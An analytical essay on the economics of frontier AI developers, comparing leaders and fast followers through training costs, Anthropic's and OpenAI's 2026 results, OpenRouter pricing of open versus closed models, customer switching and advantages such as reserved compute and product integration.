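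A follower that releases an equally good model eight months later would earn 18% of the original margin per token. It would also spend less on training, but following is the better investment only if training costs fall faster than the margin. If they fall 4.2-fold a year, the follower pays 38% of what the leader paid and, at equal sales volume, recovers a smaller share of its training spending than the leader does. If they fall 22-fold a year, as they might with the median catch-up rate and cheaper chips, the follower pays 13% and recovers a larger share.

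### Arguments about the moat

In April 2023 a Google engineer wrote an internal memo, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", which soon leaked. The engineer argued that outside developers were adapting open models so quickly and cheaply that neither company could keep its lead. According to Nicolas, this has been the main argument against AI companies' valuations ever since. In terms of the example, the critics expect the margin to fall so fast that no developer recovers its costs.

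The stock market had a similar scare after DeepSeek released R1. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company. Nvidia sells chips, so its investors were worried about chip demand rather than model makers' profits. A model maker can lose its profits to cheap rivals while chip sales keep growing, provided everyone uses more AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of computation then fell, but use grew faster and total spending kept climbing. The fear for chip demand was wrong, at least up to 2026, but that doesn't settle whether model makers can stay profitable.

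The same worry returned in July 2026, when the Vox article *AI could end up too cheap to control* argued that new Chinese models could make frontier AI a low-margin business. The article explains that investors had expected high profits because training costs so much. The cost is a burden on the leading companies, but it also protects them, because few investors would give a distant competitor enough money to match them.

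Dario Amodei has answered the sceptics by treating each model as a separate investment. In an example from a 2025 interview, a company spends $100 million training a model, which earns $200 million the following year. In that second year the company also spends $1 billion training another model, which earns $2 billion in the third year, when the company spends $10 billion on its next one. The first two models each earn twice what they cost to train, but the company's yearly loss grows from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion.

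The arithmetic is right, but the profit depends on enough customers paying for each larger model. If the third model earns only $5 billion, the company loses more on it than it made on the first two. The profit on each model also depends on how the company divides its research costs, and there is no single correct way to do that. Final training runs use only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, and the experiments behind one model often help with the next.

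In a 2024 paper, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra start from the same costs but worry more about too little competition. They describe fierce competition between model developers but warn that economies of scale could concentrate the market. If training costs $500 million and the leader sells a quadrillion tokens, it needs 50 cents per million tokens to cover training. A rival that paid the same for training but sold a tenth as many tokens would need $5, so the leader could undercut the rival and still make money.

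Falling training costs weaken this argument. If the rival waits and trains an equal model for $50 million, it also needs only 50 cents per million tokens. The leader keeps its scale advantage only while it has a better model to sell, and it has to pay for another expensive training run to get one. In *Dylan Patel*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis makes a case for concentration that relies less on old training costs. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else.

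### Anthropic's profit and OpenAI's loss

Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that competition has not yet removed the leader's margin. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from its stock-market filing. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports OpenAI's from documents for investors. The adjusted results leave out stock-based pay and, for Anthropic, charitable donations.

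| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | about $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| As a share of revenue | +19% | +15% | −150% | −109% |

Quarterly revenue is a safer measure than the annualised "run rates" that both companies quote. In October, OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

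Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of Amodei's argument. Epoch AI, using figures from The Information, puts the company's 2025 training costs at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. The models sold that year earned about $1.8 billion after serving costs, less than half of the training bill. In the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, revenue was $33.2 billion and all compute and infrastructure, including the compute used to train newer models, cost $18.8 billion. That left $14.4 billion, three and a half times the 2025 training bill.

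The company still has to pay its staff and other costs out of this, and it made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the nine months. Some of the revenue also came from models it trained in 2026. But the 2025 training bill, which looked unaffordable on that year's sales, looked modest against sales a year later, which fits Amodei's account.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A company could report losses like these because its models never pay for themselves, or because it keeps raising its training budget fast enough to outweigh the profit from models that do. OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is encouraging, but its total loss grew.

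Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin vary widely because analysts disagree about which costs to count. Nicolas cites figures of 85% and about 65% for the first nine months of 2026. The lower figure counts payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude and the cost of serving free users. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated about 44% for the second quarter. That was probably too low, since Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left that quarter even after paying for all its compute, including training. By either of the figures Nicolas cites, the margin has risen well above the 40% of 2025, while the price of a given level of AI ability was falling sharply.

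According to the filing, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is around 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, compared with a 47% quarterly fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic doesn't sell the same level of ability for long. In spring 2026 its best model on general sale was Opus, which cost $5 per million input tokens. By late in the year the newer Opus 5.5 cost $4, but the best model on general sale was now Fable 5.1, which cost $10, twice the spring price of Opus.

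### Many cheap tokens, less money

The best public data on open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models through one account. Nicolas gives figures for paid use in January and October 2026:

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Average price per million tokens, open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
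| Average price per million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Closed models' price relative to open ones | 4.3 times | 6.2 times |

By October, closed models accounted for 30% of tokens sold but 72% of revenue. Nicolas argues that their growing price premium shows buyers don't regard open and closed models as interchangeable, and that the advantage moves to a new closed model each time open developers catch up with the old one.

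That is probably right about the best models, but the growing premium is weaker evidence than it looks. If developers move their easy work to open models, the work left on closed models will be harder and need more expensive models. The average premium then rises even if no buyer has become willing to pay more for the same task. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that developers are using cheap open models for easier tasks, and that Chinese models' volume grew sevenfold from March to August. The figures also imply that closed models received about 90% of spending in January, so their share fell considerably in nine months.

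OpenRouter's customers are likely to be unusually sensitive to price, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. Nicolas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took 86% of companies' overall spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier. Open models can therefore account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter while two closed developers still receive most of the spending in the wider market.

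Leaders can also undercut their own old models with cheaper new ones. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), an economist's blog post, argues that this makes open models less of a threat than they appear. Both models in the 725-fold example came from OpenAI, so a customer who wanted o3's ability for less didn't have to switch companies. But OpenAI might not have cut the price so far without cheap competitors, and a customer who pays a tiny fraction of the old price brings in much less money unless it buys far more.

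### How easily customers move

Anthropic's filing seems to show very loyal customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in a year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

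Sacra finds that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. High retention in a market growing this fast doesn't prove that customers are tied to one supplier, because a firm could increase its spending ninefold with Anthropic and twentyfold with OpenAI.

The third quarter is consistent with this. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% a quarter to 47%, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. OpenAI's growth recovered to nearly 50% over the same months, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links to demand for its newer models and business products. Other explanations are possible, including seasonal demand, and Anthropic could hardly have kept growing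 at 144%. Both companies' sales also rose by around half, so the change was mostly in which company won new business, and existing customers may not have left.

Anthropic's contracts leave customers a lot of freedom to switch models. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. At the end of September, customers had signed for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company's revenue in the previous three months. A customer that uses a routing service, or has built its software to work with several models, can move a task to another model by changing a setting. Moving a large coding system that depends on one model's tools and behavior takes more work, because the customer has to retest everything.

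### Advantages that training does not provide

Some of the leaders' revenue would survive a rival matching their models, because it depends on other things they have.

Reserved chips are the clearest case. Anthropic rented $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, and its filing says this cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts. According to 许, SpaceX charges Anthropic three to four times the market price for some of that capacity and can take it back at 90 days' notice. A rival with an equally good model but no reserved chips would have to pay prices like these for everything it served, and might have to turn customers away.

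But reserving chips is expensive. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of capacity deals in its first filing. If customers leave or chip rents fall, a competitor that waited could pay less for compute.

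Distribution through products that customers already use seems to help less than one might expect. Google can put its Gemini models into Search, Android and its office software, and the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, but SemiAnalysis ranks Google only fifth among model developers. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, yet Anthropic, with a far smaller consumer business, had 70% more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter. Advertising makes a large audience worth more, and OpenAI began selling ads in 2026. In August, it expected about $1 billion a year from them, still a small part of its sales.

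Private usage data could extend a training lead. When programmers correct a model's code, their corrections show where it fails and what a good answer looks like. This kind of data is valuable. SemiAnalysis estimates that leading companies will spend over $10 billion on training data in 2026, and a single high-quality programming task for reinforcement learning can cost more than $10,000. But a rich follower can buy such tasks too, and many business customers don't want a supplier to keep their data. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention among the reasons for Fable's weaker reception. No public figures show how much a leader's models improve from its customers' data.

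Integration into customers' work is probably the most durable of these advantages, but pursuing it can drive some customers away. Claude Code reads a company's code, runs its tests and connects to its other tools, so replacing it means changing how people work. However, Anthropic publishes the standard it uses for those connections, which makes it easier for a competing model to connect to the same tools. A model developer that sells finished applications also competes with its own customers. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

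Application companies can also build on open weights and keep their own customers. Cursor, which makes coding software, based its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor didn't need Moonshot's training budget or a leading lab's permission, and Anthropic would have to offer a better product to win back Cursor's users.

Trust matters most to customers with confidential data. A Chinese model may match a leader's benchmark scores and still be unacceptable to a bank that doesn't want its documents sent to China. Open weights partly solve this problem, because a company outside China can run the model. The American firm Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promises not to keep customers' data. The bank would still have to decide whether it trusts the model's behaviour.
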